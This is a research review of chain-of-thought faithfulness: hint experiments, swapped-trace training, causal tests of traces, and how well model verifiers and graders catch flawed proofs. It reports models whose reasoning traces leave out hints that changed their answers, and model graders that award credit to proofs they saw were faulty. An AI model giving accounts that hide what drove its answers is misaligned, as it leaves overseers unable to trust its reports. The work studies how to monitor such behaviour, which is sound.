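*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measured how often a wrong answer comes with correct arithmetic. LLaMA-2-7B-chat solved 367 of 1,319 school mathematics problems on its first attempt. A computer algebra system checked every equation in the model's traces and found no false equation in 67.1% of the failed traces.

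For example, one problem asks how much Janet earns from her ducks' eggs. The ducks lay 16 a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The model instead wrote:

16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41, 2 × 41 = 82

Every equation is true, but the problem gives no reason to multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten. Hegde calls this a wrong plan. In another type of failure, the model misreads the question and then correctly solves the misread version. Together these two types made up 47.5% of the failures in the training set.

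An annotator who compared the egg trace with the question would mark the first step as incorrect, because the problem does not justify it. Hegde's figure of 67.1% therefore shows how much a check of the equations alone will miss, not the share of wrong answers with sound traces. The figure may be lower for current models, since LLaMA-2-7B-chat dates from 2023 and was weak even at school mathematics.

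Hegde also trained a detector to find wrong traces using their equations and text and the numbers in the question. It flagged 12% of the wrong-plan traces and 18.3% of the correct ones, so a flag was slight evidence that a trace was correct rather than wrong-plan.

A better test was to treat the trace as a formula and change one of the numbers. If the eggs cost $5 instead of $2, the method in the trace should give 5 × 41 = $205. When Hegde asked the model the changed question, it answered $450, so the trace did not predict the model's answer. Across 847 traces, those that passed this test had a right answer 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% overall.

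Failing the test meant less, because 45.5% of the traces with right answers also failed. The model got most of the changed questions wrong, so a trace could fail even if its method was sound. A trace could also pass with a wrong method if the model made the same mistake both times.

### Models trained on irrelevant traces

In all these studies, a faulty trace could still have helped the model reach its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trace needs to be about the problem. They trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

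The correct traces came from A*, a standard search method. At each step it explores the square with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left. Each line of a trace records a square that the search adds to its list or finishes with, so a program can replay the trace and check every move.

For comparison, the researchers trained one model on answers alone and another on traces they had swapped between mazes. These traces had the right format but described a search of a different maze. On mazes without loops, the models did as follows:

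| Training data | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.0% | No traces |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

On a second set of mazes, some with loops, models trained on that kind of maze with correct traces solved 56.2%. Models trained with swapped traces solved 89.1%, so the higher score did not depend on correct traces.

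Valid traces were also less common on harder mazes, as in iGSM. In a separate test of a model trained on correct traces, 87.9% of the solved mazes within the training range came with a valid trace, compared with 51.8% of the hardest solved mazes. Further training that rewarded only the answer could make valid traces even less common. On the second set of mazes, this training raised the correct-trace model's solve rate from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

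Puduppully and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the maze study, tried swapped traces on school mathematics with much less success. The model trained on swapped traces solved 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, but a model trained without any traces solved 88%. On longer problems, swapped traces were almost useless, possibly because these problems need more calculations in sequence and the model can't store intermediate results in an irrelevant trace.

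Training on scrambled traces worked better. When the researchers randomly reordered the words in the first 30% of sentences in each training trace, the model solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model trained without traces. None of the traces it produced passed the checker, but they still contained names and numbers from the problem and ended with ordinary sentences, so they were more relevant to the problem than swapped traces.

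These experiments show that a trace can help a small model without being a valid argument for its answer, so an improvement in accuracy is not evidence that the traces are sound.

These experiments show much less about large general models. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on a large amount of general text, and describe the results as largely consistent with the earlier ones. On mazes without loops, training on swapped traces raised its accuracy from 1.3% to 98.0%, but training on answers alone raised it to 99.7%. On mazes with long corridors, only correct traces led to higher accuracy than answers alone. The model solved 99.3% of these mazes after training on correct traces, 76.6% after training on swapped ones and 78.2% after training on answers alone.

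The small models also wrote irrelevant traces because the researchers had trained them to. General models learn mostly from text in which the steps of an argument are relevant to the question, so their traces may be more closely connected to their answers. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extending their results to the leading models. To find out how often those models reach right answers through invalid traces, researchers would need to give them problems like iGSM's, hard enough to cause mistakes, and check every step.

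## Does an omission show that the trace is unfaithful?

The hinted derivation of $185 leaves out only the note in the prompt that gave the model its answer. Many researchers call a trace unfaithful if it leaves out such a hint. Others call it merely incomplete, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. If a hint changed the answer and the trace does not mention it, the trace has left out a cause. But its steps may still have helped to produce the answer, and testing that requires a different experiment.

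### How a hint experiment works

A hint experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the flip cases, where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the new trace acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers $85 to the baggage question, but $185 when the prompt includes "A colleague thinks the answer is $185". This is a flip case, so the trace should mention the colleague. If the model had answered $185 both times, the hint might have made no difference, and leaving it out would not count as an omission.

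The usual score is

mention rate = flip cases in which the trace credits the hint / all flip cases

A perfect score is little evidence about the rest of the trace, which could still contain wrong arithmetic. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a wrapper around a model can score exactly 1, provided that the model always gives the same response to the same prompt and a second model correctly recognises whether the explanation credits the hint. The wrapper could do this by deleting any hint that the explanation doesn't credit and asking the model again, so that only credited hints could change an answer.

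Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an expert's opinion or a pattern in the positions of the right answers. These features changed the models' answers, but the traces did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

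Some flips have nothing to do with the hint, because small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer. The research note *Inference-Time-Compute* found that models switched answers about 1% to 5% of the time for such reasons, compared with 10% to 30% when the prompt contained a hint. In the worst case, half of the flips could be accidental, though an accidental switch would often land on an answer other than the hinted one.

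Even when the hint did change the model's answer, the experiment does not show how the model used it. According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), such an experiment establishes only that the answer differed when the hint was present and that the trace did not mention the hint. Researchers often also infer that the model chose its answer first and then wrote a trace to fit.

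### Valid traces that leave out the hint

In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards and colleagues asked whether a reader could at least recognise such traces by their faulty logic. They gave six open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters 450 questions from three sets: multiple-choice science, school mathematics and yes-or-no questions about facts. The user's guess they added to the prompts was always correct. They sampled 30 flip cases for each model.

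The first author labelled all 180 traces as acknowledging the guess, omitting it but valid, or omitting it and invalid. The percentages in the paper imply these counts:

| Model | Traces that omitted the guess | Of these, valid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30 of 30 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-LLaMA 8B | 29 of 30 | 17 |
| OLMo 7B | 30 of 30 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 27 of 30 | 15 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 28 of 30 | 15 |
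| Mistral 8B | 29 of 30 | 15 |
| All | 173 of 180 | 87 |

Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of traces omitted the guess. Half of the traces that omitted it, 87 in all, were still logically valid, so someone who checked only the steps would have passed them. Richards and colleagues conclude that traces cannot currently serve as audit evidence, even when they are correct. They prefer records of actions that a system actually carried out, such as searches and calculations by external tools.

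The researchers claim to have shown only that such traces exist, not how common they are. Ordinary prompts rarely contain a planted answer, and the researchers know of no reliable way to estimate how often a valid trace hides a decisive influence that nobody planted. They also used fairly easy questions and only one prompt per task. With 30 traces per model, the confidence intervals are too wide to rank the models, and the reliability of the labels can't be checked because only one person annotated the traces.

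The paper doesn't report how many answers would have flipped without the guess. This matters most where the guess had little effect. On school mathematics, the guess raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 by less than three percentage points, so a large share of the flips could be accidental.

Some of the answers counted as wrong may also have been missing. Without the guess, Qwen 2.5 got 89.5% of the mathematics questions right but only 15.2% of the science questions, where choosing at random among four options would give about 25%. OLMo got 10% of the yes-or-no questions right. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models often failed to put an answer in the required format. In some flip cases, the guess may only have shown the model how to format an answer.

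Richards and colleagues also say that the valid derivations did not produce the answer, but their experiment does not show this, because they changed the prompt and never the trace. If a model had reached $85, a user's guess of $185 could lead it to look for another $100, find the overweight charge and add it. The trace would then leave out the guess but correctly report the calculation that produced the answer.

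### Which hints do traces mention?

Models may have omitted the guess so often because it was right. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Cornish and Rogers, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but acknowledged fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Current models show the same pattern. The LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that every Claude model tested, along with twenty other models, was more likely to acknowledge a hint it had followed if the hint was wrong, though the samples for correct hints were often small. The pattern may arise because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the trace has to deal with the conflict, whereas a correct hint leaves nothing to explain.

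Many of these newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and all the GPT and Gemini models in the comparison, show only a summary of their reasoning. The summary may omit a hint that the full trace mentions.

Young used only wrong hints and found much higher mention rates than Chen and colleagues. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, which produced 10,276 flip cases. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% in the earlier study. To explain this gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements.

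The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a mention. Young scored the same traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. In the other, a program first counted any trace that contained certain phrases as a mention, and three other models judged the rest.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
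| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A phrase search counts "the professor said B" as acknowledging the hint, even if the trace goes on to give independent reasons for B. By this method, traces acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other hint, but by a stricter method they acknowledge it less often than most. Young's conclusion that models are least open about social pressure therefore holds for the professor's hint only under the stricter method. Anyone who labels traces for omissions needs to decide in advance whether naming a hint counts as acknowledging it.

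The result also depends on which text people read. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a final answer may omit it simply because the answer is short. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer would wrongly conclude that the model never acknowledged the hint.

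### Is the trace unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint experiments confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A trace may omit the hint but accurately report other things that mattered, or mention the hint and be wrong about everything else. They therefore think the mention rate measures how often a model reports one known influence, not whether its traces are faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly called it "a completeness failure" when models learned during training to rely on a hint without mentioning it.

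To support their argument, Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the usual experiment. They used three small models, three sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in data tags, and black squares next to the right answers in worked examples. In every setting, the trace did not mention the hint in about 80% or more of the flip cases. They then applied other tests to those traces.

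#### Replacing the trace with dots

In the filler-token test, researchers replace the whole trace with "..." and have the model answer again. If the answer changes, the trace mattered, and they count it as faithful.

The results varied widely. With black squares on easy science questions, 58 of Llama-3.2-3B's 95 traces passed. With the professor's hint on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, none of gemma-3-4b's 83 traces passed. Zaman and Srivastava later tested two larger models, and only 1 of Llama-3.3-70B's 659 traces passed when the hint was in data tags. This last result supports the view that the traces in that setting were an afterthought.

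#### Making the model forget a step

In the unlearning test, researchers retrain the model to forget what one step states, then ask the question again without a reasoning trace. If the answer changes, the model seems to have relied on that content, and the step counts as faithful. A trace counts as faithful if any of its steps does, so longer traces have more chances to pass.

On the science questions with the professor's hint, 54 of 83 usable traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed. On StrategyQA with the same hint, again none of the 83 from gemma-3-4b passed.

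A trace passes the filler-token test only if removing it changes the model's answer, but the unlearning test can be used only if the model gives the same answer with and without the trace. A trace that passes one test will therefore often be ineligible for the other, so adding up the passes would not give a meaningful total. The results do show that some traces that omit a hint contain material that affects the answer.

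#### Separating two routes to the answer

The mediation test gets closest to the disagreement. A hint can affect an answer directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. Researchers separate the two by mixing prompts and traces:

direct effect = p(hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, and the "hinted trace" is the trace the model wrote when the prompt included the hint. Researchers average both effects over many questions.

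Suppose a note in the baggage prompt wrongly suggests $85, and the model then writes the trace that omits the surcharge. The probability of answering $85 might be 0.10 with no note and the original trace, 0.30 with the note and the original trace, and 0.50 with no note and the new trace. The direct effect of the note is then 0.20 (0.30 − 0.10), and its indirect effect through the trace is 0.40 (0.50 − 0.10). The new trace makes the model more likely to answer $85 even after the note is removed.

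With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the traces mentioned the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for hints in data tags, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. Qwen-3-32B was an exception. With data tags, its hinted traces made the hinted answer less likely, so the hint must have changed the answer despite the trace.

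These results are good evidence against the claim that traces are always written after the fact. They are weaker evidence that the traces are faithful. In the invented example, the trace correctly shows how the model arrived at $85, but a reader would think the model had overlooked the surcharge and would not suspect the note's influence. The real traces include similar cases. In one, the hint led the model to treat an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. This strained reading may well have influenced the answer, but the trace does not show why the model adopted it.

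### Does it help if the model sometimes mentions the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that if a trace omits the hint only because it is a compressed account, some other trace for the same question should include it. They generated 128 responses per question and kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

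faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that none of the chosen responses mentions the hint. If 4 of 32 responses mention it, faithful@k is 0.125 for k = 1, about 0.70 for k = 8 and about 0.95 for k = 16.

With the professor's hint, gemma-3-4b got close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With data tags and black squares, the small models' curves were mostly flat. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor's hint is incompleteness, and that the flat curves indicate a different problem.

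Traces that omit the hint are still incomplete, even when the curve rises. In the example with 32 responses, four mention the hint, so the model can evidently report it, but the other 28 leave it out. A user who sees one response has an 87.5% chance of getting one that omits the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they are picking out the favourable traces, and reply that a steady rise in faithful@k does not fit mentions that occur at random. But random mentions would produce a steady rise, because faithful@k can never fall as k grows, and it rises whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't. If each response had an independent 12.5% chance of mentioning the hint, the curve would look much like the one in the example.

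They also reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every hint. That would be true only if the hints had similar chances of being mentioned. In their main experiment, with one response per question, gemma-3-4b mentioned the professor in 324 of 1,821 flip cases (18%) and the data tags in 15 of 2,927 (0.5%). If each response independently mentioned the hint at these rates, 16 responses would include at least one mention about 96% of the time for the professor and 8% for the data tags. Different rates of random mention are therefore enough to explain why one curve is steep and the other is flat.

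Another problem is that the model that judged the traces often disagreed with a human labeller. Zaman and Srivastava checked it against 100 hand-labelled traces and found a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Their figures imply that the person marked 16 traces as containing a mention and the judge marked 14, but only 5 were the same, so the judge marked 9 of the 84 traces that had no mention. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, a set of 16 traces with no mention would include at least one false alarm about 84% of the time. The flat curves show that the judge was not this unreliable for every hint. But a trace can easily name the professor without relying on the opinion, so false alarms could account for part of the steep curve.

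They repeated the filler-token and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and the results barely changed. They do not report a similar check for faithful@k.

They suggest that tight token limits cause many of the omissions, but this experiment produced more traces, not longer ones. Other evidence suggests that lack of space is not the main cause. In *Inference-Time-Compute*, ordinary Gemini and Qwen models wrote an average of 10 to 15 sentences, and one more would have been enough to mention the hint. Telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors did not significantly help. Chen and colleagues found that traces omitting the hint tended to be longer than those mentioning it, though Young found no consistent relationship between length and omission across his 12 models.

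Repeated sampling is still useful for finding hidden influences. If one response in eight mentions a note in the prompt, an auditor who reads eight responses has a good chance of learning about the note and can then remove it to see whether the answer changes. But this doesn't make the response the user relied on any more complete.

### Labels that treat gaps as unfaithfulness

Hint experiments at least involve a known influence on the answer. Some datasets instead rely on people to judge from the text alone whether a trace is faithful, and the guidelines for these judgments can contain the confusion that Zaman and Srivastava describe.

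In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 traces from four models. The instructions define a faithful trace as one that truthfully represents the model's reasoning, even if it contains errors. They make no similar allowance for omissions, and list "gaps, contradictions, missing steps" as examples of what makes a trace unfaithful. Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness, at 24.36%.

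Under these instructions, both examples would probably get the wrong label. The bare total of $185 would probably count as unfaithful, even if the model had added up all three fees without writing them down. The hinted derivation would probably count as faithful, because its steps are complete and nothing in them points to the note.

In one of the published examples, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and has kept that meaning, so it did not stand for any phrase. This is a sensible argument for the correct answer. The annotators marked it as unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation", though it is hard to see which earlier conclusion the model overturned. Even if the trace did contain an unexplained reversal, that would not show that the model had reached its answer in some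 other way.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly, and describe their signs as practical substitutes. They report kappas of 0.81 to 0.97, but these measure agreement on the final labels, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Even annotators who agree from the start that a trace skips a step may not know whether the model skipped it too.

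The choice of labels also affects which detection methods look good. On these data, language models that read a trace and judged its faithfulness usually matched the annotators' labels better than tests that altered the trace and checked the answer. Shen and colleagues take this as a weakness of the tests, but the models may have matched the annotators better because both were assessing the text.

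*C2-Faith* (2026) also treats missing steps, which it calls a lack of coverage, as a fault in faithfulness. It deletes 10% to 70% of the middle steps from 450 PRM800K solutions in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. This is a good test of whether a judge detects gaps. But the deletions were made after the model had finished its solution, so they could not change how it had reached the answer.

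In hint experiments, the label "unfaithful" can cover both incomplete traces and traces with incorrect steps. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses 1,016 traces in which a model followed a misleading hint, 889 of them labelled unfaithful. Some of these never mention the hint, and others attribute the answer to an invented source. By the repair test, the first kind is incomplete and the second contains an incorrect step.

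### What experiments add to reading

Even an expert can't tell from the text which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made "an error in the problem setup", and later that it might have put point A in the wrong place. Both sentences look like routine checks, but the first made no difference to the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

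Du and colleagues measured how much each step affects the answer by stopping the model after each step and letting it finish 50 times from there. They call a step consequential if it changes the share of runs that end in the original answer by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in one small model's solutions to mathematics problems were consequential.

In a hint experiment using the same method, Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, and the hint suggested the opposite. The model agreed with the suggested answer 37% of the time without the hint and 95% with it. The share of traces with at least one consequential step was 58% without the hint and 15% with it. For most of the hinted traces, the answer was apparently almost settled before the model wrote anything. This is much stronger evidence of an answer-first trace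 than a changed answer alone. A trace can also mention the hint without that sentence, or any other, having much effect on the answer.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate measures for whether a model needs its trace and whether a reader can use it.

To measure causal importance, they cut the trace off after k tokens and make the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability that it gives its original answer at that point, and p_T the probability after the full trace of T tokens, then

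causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the sum runs over every cut from k = 1 to T. The result is zero if the model is as likely to give its answer after any part of the trace as after the whole trace.

To measure sufficiency, they delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is 1 if the other model gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. Four of the baggage traces might score as follows:

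| Trace | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full derivation ($185) | High if the model needs the steps, low if it can add the fees without them | 1 |
| Bare total ($185) | Near zero | 0, because nothing is left once the answer is gone |
| Forgotten surcharge ($85) | High or low | 0 if the other model notices the overweight bag in the question, otherwise 1 |
| Hinted derivation ($185) | Low if the note settles the answer | 1 |

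The full derivation and the hinted one have the same text, so sufficiency can't distinguish them. Causal importance can do so only if the model needs to write out the steps when there is no note, and for a sum this easy, it might not. In the comments on *Inference-Time-Compute*, one of the researchers similarly objects that tests that cut or corrupt a trace could never show that a trace for "10 + 10" is faithful, because the model doesn't need one. Low causal importance therefore shows that the answer did not depend on the written steps, but not that the model did something different from what they describe.

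Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues call their sufficiency measure permissive because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. A low score is more informative than a high one, since it means the trace is too vague for another model to follow.

To study how training affects both measures, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks and rewarded it only for right answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without any trace did about as well, which suggests that the traces had contributed little. Adding either measure to the reward generally improved both without reducing accuracy, so training doesn't have to produce traces like these.

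Researchers can also look for inconsistencies without planting a hint. Arcuschin et al. (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025) asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, but reading either trace alone might not reveal the error.

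Although they disagree, the two sides recommend similar methods. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), the paper Zaman and Srivastava respond to in their title, recommends that researchers back up traces with experiments on the model. Zaman and Srivastava recommend that researchers report results from mediation analysis and from tests that corrupt the trace, alongside mention rates.

The tests themselves need checking, however, and for that researchers need cases where they already know some of what the model did. *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines* describes one approach, which uses tasks that a model can supposedly solve only by taking certain steps. In its example, the model starts at point A on a small network and always follows the outgoing link with the lowest number:

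| Link | Number |
|---|---|
| A to B | 5 |
| A to C | 2 |
| B to D | 1 |
| B to E | 3 |
| C to B | 1 |

The correct route is A, C, B, D. If a model answers D, the guidelines assume it must have gone through C, so a trace that never mentions C has left out part of the model's reasoning. In a task like this, an omission would be evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

However, the example is not quite strict enough to show that the model performed the missing step. A model that wrongly went straight from A to B would also end at D, and one that guessed between the two points with no outgoing links would end there half the time. Researchers have to rule out such shortcuts before concluding that the model performed a step without reporting it.

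Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built BonaFide, a set of 3,066 labelled traces from ten models, using tasks whose answers reveal which intermediate steps were necessary. They checked how well existing measures of faithfulness matched the labels. Most measures did little better than chance and got worse on longer traces. Given one faithful and one unfaithful trace, the best measure would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For individual steps, the best figure was 59%.

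## Can models or proof checkers do the checking instead?

Annotators and reviewers spent about two and a half hours on each solution in Hard2Verify. People can't spend that long on every trace, so developers use automatic verifiers, models or programs that label steps in place of a person. A model can read and grade a trace, a program can check a trace written in a fixed format, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof written in a formal language.

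Model graders often miss gaps or misjudge how serious they are. A program can easily find a skipped rule, but only if it has a complete list of the rules. Lean rejects every gap in a proof, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement.

### How well do models find faulty steps?

Plain accuracy flatters a lenient verifier. Experts marked 1,080 of Hard2Verify's 1,860 steps as correct, so a verifier that passed every step would be right 58% of the time without finding a single fault. Pandit and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy:

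balanced accuracy = (share of correct steps passed + share of incorrect steps caught) / 2

A verifier that passes everything scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, no better than random guessing.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers in October 2025, and GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on steps. They also report the harmonic mean of the two shares, which falls sharply if either share is low. Together, the two scores are enough to work out the shares themselves:

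| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Correct steps passed | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 94% or 79% | 79% or 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 97% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 98% | 10% |

For GPT-5, the scores don't show how large each share was. The weak verifiers clearly failed because they marked nearly every step correct. Models that were better at solving hard problems also tended to find faults better, so current models would probably do better than these.

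Giving a verifier more time to reason helped more than asking it repeatedly. With longer reasoning, the harmonic mean for gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

GPT-5 also located the first faulty step more accurately when it labelled every step. Its balanced accuracy was 70.6% when the prompt asked only for the first error, and 76.7% when the researchers took the first step it had labelled incorrect. Most of the stronger verifiers also improved, but some weaker ones got worse on the harmonic mean.

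These scores don't show how well a model finds gaps, because Hard2Verify labels both gaps and errors as incorrect. Two examples suggest that a weaker verifier can miss both. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the two faulty steps described earlier: the claim that a model had proved for only one input, and the proof that skipped a case.

### How model graders misjudge gaps

A grader that gives partial credit has to find a fault and decide how much it matters. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade olympiad proofs from 0 to 7, with only the problem and the proof in the prompt. The model separated correct proofs from flawed ones fairly well, but it gave too many points to proofs that people had graded between 0 and 4, and it tended to give credit for incomplete outlines.

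On one of the two sets of proofs, its grades were off by 2.3 points on average. Giving every proof the average grade would have produced a smaller average error, about 1.9 points.

Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to judge progress on an approach that it could not complete itself. They therefore gave the model correct solutions from an online forum. The model picked the ones most similar to the proof, broke them into main steps, divided the seven points among those steps and then graded the proof. They report that this brought the model's grades closer to the human graders'.

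Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built a grader called ProofGrader in a similar way. It gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median grade. Its grades were off by 0.93 points on average.

Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which ProofGrader's runs had differed from the experts' scores by two points or more. ProofGrader often treated a fatal logical error, such as a failed attempt to reduce the problem to a simpler one, as a minor gap in justification. A grader could have made the same mistake with the false claim about cutting a rectangle into strips.

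ProofGrader also graded some proofs too low, because it took off points for not justifying trivial steps or counted one flaw twice. It gave too much credit about as often as too little, so making it stricter overall would have corrected some grades and made others less accurate.

In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues compared seven model judges with experts and found the same two problems. The most reliable judge overall, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The experts took marks off for missing assumptions and false premises, whereas the models often gave partial credit for persuasive structure.

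In complex analysis, however, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 penalised unstated steps that the experts tended to accept, and their scores were about 0.15 lower than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1.

An overall pass rate can hide these disagreements. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, the closest of any judge to the experts' 67.7%, but it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones. Anyone who uses a model to estimate how often proofs fail should therefore report both error rates, as with human annotators.

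More detailed instructions made little difference. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without a derivation. The correlation between its scores and the experts' scores went from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that the model's scores depended mainly on its own standard for what a proof needs.

### When a marking scheme makes a grader worse

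A marking scheme lists what a proof should contain, so it should help a grader notice omissions. It usually helped in Ma and colleagues' tests. A single run of o3 was off by 0.96 points on average with a marking scheme and a reference solution, and by 1.68 points without them.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found that the same material can also mislead a grader. They planted faults in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade the resulting 48 proofs. Models then graded the proofs with two prompts. The short one contained only the problem and the proof. The fuller one added a reference solution and a marking scheme, and asked for points on each item in the scheme.

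The experts gave one of these proofs 1 point out of 7. GPT-5 Mini graded it 16 times with each prompt. Its grades averaged 2.94 points with the short prompt, and it gave the full 7 points every time with the fuller one.

With the short prompt, GPT-5 Mini flagged an equivalence on which the proof depended as unjustified, and an inequality as asserted "without clear derivation". The extra material in the fuller prompt made the model stop reporting the missing derivation, and it called the argument containing the same inequality "clear and valid".

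Ospanov and colleagues think smaller models match a proof to the wording of the marking scheme without checking its claims. Their test may have encouraged this, because they made the faulty proofs by editing reference solutions, and much of the text would still match. The models may also have filled in the missing argument from the reference solution, as human annotators sometimes do.

The researchers chose this extreme case because the two prompts led to such different grades. Across all the models, the fuller prompt improved agreement with the experts, raising weighted kappa by 0.06 on average.

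Ospanov and colleagues name three smaller models that did worse with the fuller prompt. GPT-5 Mini's kappa fell from 0.46 to 0.42, and its average error grew from 1.77 to 1.92 points. The paper's tables show a larger drop in kappa for a fourth model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 0.45 to 0.29. No model reached a kappa of 0.70 with either prompt, while the two experts had a kappa of 0.76 with each other. The small differences could easily be due to chance, because there were only 48 proofs.

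#### Finding a flaw and giving credit anyway

Some models identified a serious flaw but still gave a generous grade. In one proof that the experts gave 0, the first step defined a graph incorrectly and every later step relied on that graph. GPT-5 Mini, using the fuller prompt, wrote that the definition was wrong and that later steps depended on it, but gave partial credit for those steps. Its average grade was 5.62 with that prompt and 0.75 with the short one.

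The later steps rely on a faulty premise, so they contain what Mukherjee and colleagues call accumulation errors. A grader who goes through a marking scheme item by item may miss this dependence by treating each item as a separate question. Someone using a list of required rules could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to record where each error came from.

Grading a proof repeatedly doesn't fix this problem, because the model tends to make the same mistake each time. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 grades agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 proofs, and a majority vote was no better than a single attempt.

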